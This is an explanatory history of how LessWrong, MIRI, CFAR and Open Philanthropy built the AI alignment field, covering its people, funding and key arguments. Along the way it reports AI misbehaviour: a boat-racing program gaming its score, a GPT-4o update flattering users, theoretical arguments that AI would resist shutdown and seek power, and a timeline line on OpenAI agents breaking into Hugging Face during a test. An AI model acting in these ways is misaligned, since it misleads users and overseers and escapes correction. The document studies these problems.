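# How the LessWrong community and its allies helped build the AI alignment field

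## What AI alignment is and who first worked on it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, especially those more capable than people, pursue the goals their designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes evaluating dangerous abilities and developing policy on severe AI risks. Much of the work concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The field began around 2000 with a few people on internet mailing lists. Within about 15 years it had foundations, university institutes and a presence at leading AI companies.

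Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the term should cover any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on biased algorithms and breaches of privacy. They also find that people in the field often talk and act as though it covered only catastrophes from future systems. This habit dates from the field's beginning, because the first people to work on alignment came to it by thinking about machines far more intelligent than humans.

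### The problem

Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want from a learning system, so they reward it for something they can measure. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what happened when the company trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward. Human players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward anyway, assuming that a high score would mean racing well.

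The program found an isolated lagoon where it could steer its boat in a circle and knock over the same three targets, timing each turn to the moment they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the program scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, without finishing the race. It had correctly maximised the score the researchers chose, but that score was a poor measure of what they wanted. One remedy OpenAI proposed was to have people judge the program's play. The company thought that even a very small amount of such feedback might have kept the boat out of the lagoon.

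Feedback from people can go wrong in much the same way, as OpenAI found nine years later. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blames a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The diagnosis is less certain than for the boat, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and offered only an early assessment. Before the launch, the company's tests mostly looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days. It had relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and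 to test it, so the tests shared a weakness with the training.

In both cases people noticed the fault and could undo it. The serious form of the alignment problem concerns a system capable enough to pursue a mistaken goal in the world and to interfere with anyone who tries to correct it.

### Why a few people thought it urgent

People worried about controlling intelligent machines before AI alignment was a field. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, a secondary chronology, includes a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and a 1965 article by another mathematician, I. J. Good. Good proposed that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that this machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". For the next thirty-five years, that condition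 remained a subject for essays and science fiction.

In 2000, at age twenty, the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By MIRI's account, the founders at first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to believe that such an AI would not necessarily share human morality, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. He called the goal "Friendly AI"; the word "alignment" came more than a decade later.

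In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues begin the institute's case for urgency with Good's argument that a machine that has made itself smarter will find further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. The next step was Yudkowsky's own conclusion that intelligence alone would not make the machine's goals humane. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro added that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, almost whatever its goal. Together, these claims imply that nobody would get a second try, so researchers would have to solve the problem before anyone built the machine. Since nobody knew how long that would take, there was reason to start even if the machine's arrival was distant and uncertain.

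Much depends on the first step. If machines improve gradually and people can repair each fault as it appears, then a boat circling in a lagoon is an ordinary engineering problem. Little in AI researchers' own experience suggested that progress would be more sudden. As late as August 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that AI scientists openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

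### The early groups

The first meeting places were mailing lists for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted "The Plan to Singularity" to one of these, the Extropians list, and to two others. His own list, SL4 (for "Shock Level Four"), covered superintelligent AI and threats to human survival as well as transhumanism. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates SL4's first email to 6 February 2000, while LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* says the list was created around 2001. The 2000 date is more specific and probably more accurate.

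The Singularity Institute followed on 27 July 2000 and, unlike the lists, aimed to build an AI. Its stated purpose on tax forms was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 it began developing a programming language, Flare, to help do this, but dropped it in 2003. The word "Friendly" seems slightly at odds with MIRI's account, in which Yudkowsky recognized the problem of human values only after the founding. Perhaps the founders wanted a benevolent machine from the start and only later began to doubt that benevolence would come with intelligence.

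In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about forming accurate beliefs despite problems such as wishful thinking and overconfidence. For Yudkowsky, the blog was part of his work on AI. According to LessWrong, people on SL4 had exasperated him by failing to reason in ways he thought obvious, and his own research was going more slowly than he wanted. He decided to teach people to reason first, then find AI safety researchers among them. In 2009 he used his posts to start LessWrong, a community blog where others could write too, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog. (The change happened in February according to LessWrong, or early March according to the EA Forum.) The people who gathered around the two sites to discuss reasoning and AI risk became known as the rationalist community. The Singularity Institute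 also used LessWrong to find recruits.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and careers do the most good, came to AI by comparing its risks with other causes, such as malaria and factory farming. At first, AI risk fared poorly in these comparisons. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, held talks with the Singularity Institute in 2011, and in May 2012 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. According to Timelines, the ties between AI safety and the still young movement grew stronger from 2013.

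SL4, the institute, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong were not a single body even in the early years, although Yudkowsky had a hand in all of them. Hanson spent the last two months of 2008 arguing with Yudkowsky on their shared blog about how suddenly AI would surge ahead. Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010, worked there on OpenCog, a project to build general AI. Many people read LessWrong for the material on reasoning and had no wish to work on AI.

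The field's founders were Yudkowsky, the Atkinses, the institute's early staff and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was writing about superintelligence at Oxford. Allies such as Hanson and the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn contributed arguments or money but kept their own interests. Others joined later, mostly after 2013, including Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna; the founders of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic; and a growing number of academics.

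These people have often worked against one another. MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment, while Anthropic, which Timelines lists among the new AI safety organisations of 2021, builds some of the most capable models in the world. It would be wrong to say that the community as a whole wanted either thing.

### The field in about 2010

Timelines lists only three organisations in AI safety from 2000 to 2012: the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Paid jobs were correspondingly rare, and not all of them were in research. The Singularity Institute had a president, Michael Vassar, a media director and a chief operating officer, and it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, whose topics extended to regenerative medicine. Some of its research came from visiting fellows, through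 a programme it set up in 2009. Three of these fellows helped write the paper that made the case for urgency.

The sums were small. In the winter of 2005–06 Thiel matched $100,000 of donations to the institute, and five years later Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match up to $125,000. In 2009 the institute reported $118,803 in thefts, which Timelines attributes to two former employees. An intern uncovered the thefts, and the institute then hired her as its chief compliance officer.

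AI researchers' views on these ideas are unusually well documented because their professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), held a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its president, Eric Horvitz, convened the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, but nobody from the Singularity Institute. Horvitz and Selman reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. One group on the panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The chairs did not explain the reasoning behind that judgement, so it is better evidence of what leading researchers believed than of whether they were right.

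The panel was not wholly dismissive. Its members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Another small sign of interest came in December 2009, when the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky for the first time.

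In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as too alarmist. Five years on, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. This is one person's recollection, though he was well placed to know, and it suggests that much of the change in opinion came from progress in AI rather than from the founders' arguments.

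### Turning points, 2000–2026

The main events, mostly as Timelines dates them:

- **2000:** Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute.
- **2009:** Yudkowsky starts LessWrong.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI more capable than people.
- **2015:** Elon Musk and Sam Altman back the founding of OpenAI.
- **2016:** Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area and begins to increase its giving.
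- **2017:** Open Philanthropy grants $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI.
- **2021:** Dario and Daniela Amodei and others who had left OpenAI start Anthropic.
- **2022:** The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses, taking a new AI safety fund with it, and OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **2023:** An open letter calls for a pause in AI development, and Britain and the United States create AI safety institutes.
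- **2025:** Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **2026:** OpenAI's agents break into the company Hugging Face during a test in July, as the evaluation group METR (August 2026) describes in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...".

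## How an online forum produced ideas, recruits and donors

Yudkowsky hoped that some of the people he taught to reason would go on to work on AI. Most of LessWrong's readers never did, but in 2010 the field was so small that a handful of recruits a year could change it. Recruits tended to find the essays first, then meet other readers, attend a workshop or two, and finally take a job or start giving money. Few readers got as far as a job or a donation, and many people skipped a stage.

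### The Sequences and the Harry Potter story

The essays came first. Yudkowsky had arranged his blog posts into "Sequences", series to read in order. Most of the posts concern ordinary mistakes in reasoning, and they approach AI indirectly. In "An Alien God", the post that respondents to LessWrong's 2014 survey most often named as a favourite, he describes evolution as a process that designs intricate things without anything a person would recognise as a purpose. A reader who accepts this is closer to believing that an AI might also be very competent and indifferent to people.

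A fair number of users seem to have read the Sequences closely. In *2014 Survey Results*, which covers 1,503 people, 28.4 percent said they had read all or almost all of them, and another 16.1 percent said they had read about three-quarters. About 7 percent had never heard of them.

In the survey, 25.6 percent of respondents said Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* had led them to LessWrong, almost twice as many as named a friend. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the story's first chapter to February 2010 and its last to March 2015. In this version, Harry has a scientist for an adoptive father and runs experiments on magic. AI hardly appears in the story, but some funders took it seriously as a recruiting tool. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within effective altruism, put up $28,000 to give copies to winners of mathematical olympiads.

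Half the respondents were 26 or younger, 36.8 percent were students, and only 42 people gave AI as their profession. So the forum mostly reached programmers and students, many of whom had not yet settled on a career, rather than people already working in AI.

### Meetups, workshops and jobs

About a third of the respondents had been to a local meetup, and one in ten went regularly. The Singularity Institute's Summits, which ran from 2006 to 2012, drew scientists and investors who might never have visited an online forum. Omohundro presented his argument about the drives of advanced AI at the 2007 Summit, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind met Thiel through the 2010 Summit.

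In 2012 the institute moved its rationality teaching to a new charity, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), whose founders included Anna Salamon, Julia Galef and the mathematician Andrew Critch. CFAR ran residential workshops lasting several days, with exercises such as imagining that a plan has already failed and asking what went wrong. By 2014, 7.3 percent of the survey's respondents had attended one. The workshops also helped ambitious people meet. The physicist Max Tegmark has said that four of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute, which later organised open letters on AI, were CFAR alumni, and that CFAR was "instrumental" in its creation. Critch later did research at MIRI.

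With CFAR teaching rationality, the institute could narrow its own work. It sold the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, as Timelines records, and in 2013 took the name MIRI. Its director at the time, Luke Muehlhauser, turned it away from public outreach and towards mathematics. He had taken the organiser's route into the field: he was writing an atheist blog when he came across Yudkowsky's work, joined the institute in 2011 and was running it by the end of that year. (His old blog, Common Sense Atheism, still accounted for 21 of the respondents in 2014.)

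The mathematics concerned idealised reasoning agents. In one early problem, a machine designing its own successor has to trust the successor's reasoning, but theorems by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb limit what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. MIRI invited mathematicians and programmers to workshops, usually about a week long, to work on such problems. At one of the first, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and others found that a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities, can avoid one classic paradox of self-reference if it tolerates a tiny imprecision.

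MIRI also used the workshops to assess possible hires. Nate Soares, a Google software engineer who had been reading LessWrong, attended one in December 2013, joined MIRI in 2014 and became its executive director in 2015. Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, later went to OpenAI rather than MIRI. There he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021.

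Other readers gave money. The 1,011 people who answered the survey's question about gifts to MIRI and CFAR reported giving an average of $512, or roughly $517,000 in total. At least three-quarters had given nothing, so most of the money probably came from a few large gifts. The biggest donors did not need meetups or workshops to get involved. Tallinn, for instance, contacted Yudkowsky after reading his essays.

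### What the surveys can and cannot show

LessWrong's survey covers people who already used the site and were willing to fill in a long questionnaire. It doesn't show how many readers of the Sequences were unimpressed and left, or how people who never saw the site came to work on AI.

Surveys of effective altruists reach a wider group, but they ask how people first heard of effective altruism, which is only a rough guide to how they heard of AI risk. In 2014 LessWrong was the most common answer, at 39.1 percent. By 2019 its share had fallen to 9.6 percent, level with the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, according to Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 How EAs Get Involved*. Some of this fall must be real, because by then people had many more ways into the movement. But the 2014 figure may also have been too high, because *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* had no list of effective altruists to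 sample from, and warned that it might have reached too many people from some groups and too few from others.

In 2020, Open Philanthropy invited people to take a survey if its staff and advisers expected them to do valuable "longtermist" work, meaning work to benefit the far future, much of it on AI. About 200 replied, judging what had most increased the good they could do. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Eli Rose places Yudkowsky's writings in the top group on several measures, along with Bostrom's works and 80,000 Hours. LessWrong and CFAR ranked somewhat lower.

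Open Philanthropy's estimates from that survey put the cost per unit of "weighted impact" at about $46 for LessWrong, $88 for 80,000 Hours and $273 for CFAR. The figures were published by Lightcone Infrastructure, which now runs LessWrong. In a second survey, in 2023, about 350 people named their most important influences. They listed 80,000 Hours about 125 times, Yudkowsky's writing 45 times and the rest of LessWrong 40 times.

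Rose cautions that the 2020 data consist mainly of success stories. The invitations went to people a funder and its advisers already knew and rated highly, and the data leave out people the community had put off entirely. Even those who stayed complained more often about organisations and writings with rationalist ties than about others. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, a set of interviews from Nonlinear, gives a similar warning about survivorship bias.

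What counts as a first source is also unclear. When a friend had only recommended the Harry Potter story, Open Philanthropy credited the story, although 79 of the 217 first encounters involved a personal contact in some way. None of the surveys can show what these people would have done without LessWrong. Their median age at first encounter was 20, and some might well have read Bostrom's book two years later instead.

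### What the forum offered that journals did not

One of Lightcone's donors, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the forecast *AI 2027*, has described trying to discuss AI risk while studying philosophy at the University of North Carolina. He had little success with students and professors there, but on LessWrong he could post an idea and get comments quickly. A philosophy paper on the same subject took him ten times as long to write, then years to publish, and more years to draw replies from people he did not already know.

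The forum also helped by accepting writing that would not suit a journal. A post could run to many thousands of words, start from a thought experiment and admit to being half finished. Readers' votes moved posts up or down within hours, though votes measured what readers liked and were a poor substitute for expert review. Because so many users had read the Sequences, a writer could use a term such as "paperclip maximiser" (an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips) without explaining it. Salamon argued in 2016 that the value lay in having a single conversation, where people answered one another and built on points that others had established.

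Forum discussion could produce real mathematics. In 2010 the programmer Vladimir Slepnev posted a result about programs that can read each other's code and must choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If each program cooperates whenever it can prove that the other will, each proof seems to depend on the other, but Löb's theorem implies that both proofs exist, so both programs cooperate. Researchers at MIRI's workshops later generalised the result and wrote it up as a paper.

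### How one idea travelled

Omohundro predicted that AI systems would protect themselves and pursue resources. These two aims are now known as convergent instrumental goals, because they would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. Timelines lists an earlier example from fiction, the 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, in which a computer program comes to pursue both. Omohundro's 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", was the first well-known technical statement of the idea. He argued that even a machine built to play chess would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care, because it could not win games while it was off.

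Users of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong took up the idea, usually through the example of the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom had introduced in a 2003 paper. They argued over whether a real AI would have a fixed final goal at all, and one of them commented for years in character as a paperclip maximiser named Clippy. In 2012 Bostrom restated Omohundro's argument in the journal *Minds and Machines* as the "instrumental convergence thesis", which he limited to aims that help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the thesis to a much larger audience.

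The idea was still informal. Alex Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, tried to prove a version of it and posted his drafts on LessWrong, where other users commented on them. The result rests mainly on counting outcomes. Suppose a machine can let itself be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to come first, so staying on is the best choice three times out of four. If staying on instead gave it ninety-nine outcomes to choose from, staying on would be best ninety-nine times in a hundred. Turner, Critch and other colleagues proved this for a broad class of environments in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", which they presented in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

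The theorems are about perfectly optimal behaviour under goals drawn more or less at random. Training does not pick goals at random or produce perfect optimisers, and Turner has since warned against treating the results as predictions about trained systems. Still, Omohundro's argument took thirteen years to get from his paper to a major machine-learning conference. For much of that time LessWrong was one of the few places where people worked on it, and the forum helped to produce someone who could formalise it.

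### Ideas that came from elsewhere

Other people reached similar conclusions without LessWrong. In a 1979 book of interviews, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described the difficulty of aligning the goals of very intelligent machines with those of humans. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risks of AGI at some length in 2004, and MIRI later judged his analysis independent of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. When Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended concern about AI in 2016, they credited Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960. Russell had also worked since the late 1990s, independently of the forum, on inferring what someone wants from how they behave, which became an important strand of alignment research.

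Bostrom and Shane Legg are harder to classify. Bostrom wrote about superintelligence in 1998, before the Singularity Institute existed, but he and Yudkowsky knew each other from the transhumanist mailing lists, and *Superintelligence* draws on Yudkowsky's work. Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, wrote his 2008 doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, an academic AI theorist. But he had earlier worked for Goertzel, and he spoke at the 2010 Summit. These people belonged to the same small circle, and it may not be possible to say who influenced whom.

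The argument that advanced AI could be dangerous would therefore exist without LessWrong, but it is less clear that a research field would. Wiener, Good and Posner each made the argument and then returned to their other work, and none of them gathered an audience of young programmers who might work on the problem full time.

### Decline, relaunch and the Alignment Forum

Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned most of his attention to fiction, and Scott Alexander, the site's other leading writer, moved to his own blog, Slate Star Codex. By 2015, according to the EA Forum, activity on LessWrong was a fraction of what it had been. A new full-time team, which Oliver Habryka came to lead, rebuilt the software and relaunched the site in late 2017. Yudkowsky published his book *Inadequate Equilibria* there chapter by chapter, and activity on the site recovered.

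In 2018 the team added the AI Alignment Forum, which replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a smaller site for MIRI's kind of mathematics. Anyone can read it, but only members can post or comment there directly, and the moderators admit people mainly for their earlier work on alignment. Everything on it also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. Alignment Forum members can also promote good posts and comments from LessWrong to the Forum, so a newcomer can earn membership without a degree or a job in the field.

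The aim was to let people learn the subject without knowing the right researchers. Lightcone Infrastructure, judging its own work, claims that in 2017 learning it from public materials took more than 200 hours, if it was possible at all, and that by 2020 a beginner could do it in 20 to 30. Rohin Shah of DeepMind was more measured, writing in 2020 that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

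### Lightcone's finances and role now

In 2021 the LessWrong team renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure and expanded beyond websites. It ran shared offices during 2022 and early 2023, wrote the software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to allocate grants, and turned a Berkeley inn into Lighthaven, a conference campus of about 30,000 square feet.

Lighthaven nearly covered its costs in 2025, earning about $3.2 million and spending about $3.6 million, including $1 million of mortgage interest. LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects used a further $1.7 million in donations, and Lightcone also had to pay $1 million of interest deferred from 2024, which left donors to cover $3.1 million in all. Habryka estimates that advertising would bring in about $40,000 a year, while LessWrong costs over $1 million. Mikhail Samin, who advises against giving to Lightcone, objects that the forum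 needs far less money than the organisation spends.

Institutional money has become scarce. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* records $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for projects other than LessWrong. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, withdrew from this area of giving before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to continue. In December 2025 Habryka wrote that Lightcone needed about $2 million for the next year and would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million. By August 2026 one of its donation pages showed $1,458,355.

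LessWrong had about 4.2 million users in 2025, almost twice as many as in earlier years, and the *AI 2027* website, which Lightcone designed, had about 5 million. The forum's moderators now spend much of their time rejecting posts written by chatbots. The donor who found discussion on LessWrong that he could not get at his university expects the forum to matter less in future, because AGI has become a popular subject and people have many other places to talk about it.

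## How Open Philanthropy went from sceptic to main funder

Holden Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, from people in the circle around Overcoming Bias. That same year, he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell to look for charities with proven results. GiveWell (2010) published his view that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong choice for a donor. By March 2017 he was running Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, which had just committed $30 million to OpenAI.

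### The 2012 critique

Karnofsky (2012) thought the institute's plan would be dangerous even if it worked. He asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a machine far more intelligent than people, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked a formal argument that its goals were safe. He put the chance of catastrophe at more than 90 percent if the institute then switched the machine on, because he thought complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. He quoted Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer who wrote on LessWrong, on how cryptography researchers prove that a scheme is secure, then discover an error in the proof or in their definition of "secure".

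The objection Karnofsky came to rely on most was that the institute had an "agent" in mind, while he expected people to be able to use AGI as a "tool". Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It works out possible routes, scores each for distance and traffic, and displays the best one, which the driver can take or ask to replace. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the winning action itself. Karnofsky based his expectation on the fact that in nearly all existing programs, a programmer can separate the calculation from the action. A tool would have no reason to trick anyone, and it could help researchers work out how to build a safe agent later.

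Most of the institute's writings were based on the assumption that AI would be an agent. In his paper on the drives of advanced AI, Omohundro defined an AI as a system with goals, which was the point Karnofsky disputed. When the institute's staff did consider a machine that only answers questions, they pictured it as a confined agent.

In conversation, some supporters had told Karnofsky that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He thought a tool could go through a fixed number of rewrites and become a better tool. Others said that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power over rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless was unlikely to slow down and apply the institute's theory of safe goals, so it made more sense to work on stopping such people.

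He also doubted that the theory would still matter when AGI arrived. He thought specialised programs might change the world so much first that work done in 2012 would be like trying to design Facebook before anyone had the internet.

He was harsher about the organisation. Its staff and supporters seemed to think they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this. He had enjoyed the Sequences, but thought they didn't prove their author was rational, just as good essays on basketball wouldn't prove he was a good player. The institute passed up chances to test itself, and its staff spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training instead of AI. The 2009 theft came to more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. Some supporters argued that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny, but Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Vassar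 all rejected this. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a fund and wait for better organisations.

Karnofsky gave particular weight to the lack of impressive endorsements. He thought that if the institute's claims were important and its arguments good, it should have won over more prominent people. Its supporters pointed to Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but after watching both men speak at Singularity Summits, Karnofsky suspected that they disagreed with the institute. He later explained that he had thought important topics usually have experts, and that experts who ignore an argument probably know what is wrong with it. In 2012 his best guess was that the experts had noticed the difference between tools and agents.

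Muehlhauser, still new as director, replied in a comment on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He accepted the complaints about the institute's past competence. He thought Karnofsky was wrong about tools but admitted that the institute had never published a clear answer.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky explained the change in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2016. He had moved to San Francisco in 2013 and begun to meet people who worked on machine learning. He gathered that most of their colleagues took no interest in MIRI's questions or avoided them for fear of seeming unserious. Few had a definite objection, which made it less likely that the experts had a strong counterargument they had not shared.

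GiveWell had by then set up a branch for riskier, harder-to-measure giving, which became Open Philanthropy. In January 2014 its staff began a short study of AI risk, and later that year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky, who had skimmed the book before it came out, found its message much like MIRI's, though clearer, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that aligning a machine's values with people's was a real problem. Karnofsky found the criticisms he read weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced him that he had misread the experts.

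He had also learned more about how AI worked. In reinforcement learning a program learns by acting, so an agent may be easier to build than a tool. Deep learning trains large networks of simple units, and the resulting systems are hard to inspect. This weakened his assumption that a tool could show people its reasoning. MIRI had also become better run, and he had come to think more highly of effective altruists.

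Famous people helped change his mind. He had heard much the same message from MIRI for years, but it persuaded him only when he saw how others received Bostrom's version. But he had also predicted that experts would produce a strong objection once they paid attention, and they did not. By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. He decided to give less weight to a lack of expert endorsements in future.

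For a while Karnofsky wondered whether he had arrived too late, because Musk had just put up $10 million for the Future of Life Institute to distribute to research on keeping AI beneficial. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes how Open Philanthropy helped the institute choose among the proposals. Open Philanthropy then added about $1.2 million to fund more of them. Over the same year Karnofsky came to expect powerful AI sooner than he had before, and in 2016 he made the subject a priority.

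### How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI

At Open Philanthropy, a programme officer normally investigated a possible grant, with help from outside advisers if the subject was technical. A few senior people then decided whether to make it, and Karnofsky meant them to rely on their own judgement, much as partners in an investment firm do. Good Ventures usually paid for it. For large or unusual grants, Open Philanthropy published its reasons after showing them to the recipient, and sometimes added a forecast or a list of personal ties.

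Open Philanthropy's 2016 investigation of MIRI was more thorough than most. It asked for MIRI's best recent work, preferably by newer staff, and received five results. All came from agent foundations, MIRI's research on idealised reasoning agents. Four dealt with "logical uncertainty", or how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on AI, divided up the four written papers so that two advisers read each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research might make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

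The reviewers found most of the work technically demanding but unimpressive, with one clear exception, a paper on how a proof-checking program can reason about itself. The advisers thought the five results together amounted to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They also strongly agreed that the research was unlikely to help if "transformative" AI (AI with effects on the scale of a historic turning point) arrived within 20 years through deep learning. MIRI had predicted that reviewers with so little time would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. That made the reviews harder to interpret, but Open Philanthropy could not think of a better test.

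Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, intended for one year. It had decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It was unsure of its assessment because so few people were qualified to judge the work. MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, and the advisers generally agreed that it deserved something for that. MIRI also attracted new people to the field and approached the problem with unusual pessimism, which Open Philanthropy thought useful for finding flaws in standard methods. But MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

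According to MIRI (2016), the grant was still its largest to date, worth about a quarter of its annual budget. MIRI got much more the following year, largely because of one review. One of the five results was an unpublished one on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, which MIRI considered better than its older work. By late 2017 a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed this result and praised it highly. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* records a grant of $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research, but it now had better reason to think the work might prove extremely valuable. It had also made enough other grants that a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

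In February 2019, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, according to its page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. This time a Committee for Effective Altruism Support handled the grant, though Open Philanthropy's view of the arguments for and against had changed little.

### Berkeley and OpenAI

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy had a much easier decision to make about funding Stuart Russell. It awarded $5,555,550 over five years to launch a centre whose research would include how a machine could infer people's values from their behaviour, according to its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016*. Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He would not have announced it without substantial new money.

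Open Philanthropy wanted the centre to make AI safety a normal subject for academics. Its research on the history of philanthropy suggested that donors who succeed in building new fields very often fund academic centres. It also thought Russell was more focused on the dangers of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of his seniority. It forecast a 50 percent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its advisers. Open Philanthropy later renewed the grant with $11,955,246 over another five years. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates the renewal to January 2021.

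OpenAI received far more. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the grant was $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with another director. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this partnership in reply. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research wherever he saw promising work.

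Open Philanthropy justified the sum by the influence it would gain at OpenAI, rather than by the safety benefits of OpenAI's research, most of which aimed at the time to make AI more capable. It reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more say over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. A close relationship with OpenAI could therefore be worth a great deal, even if the chance of making a difference was small.

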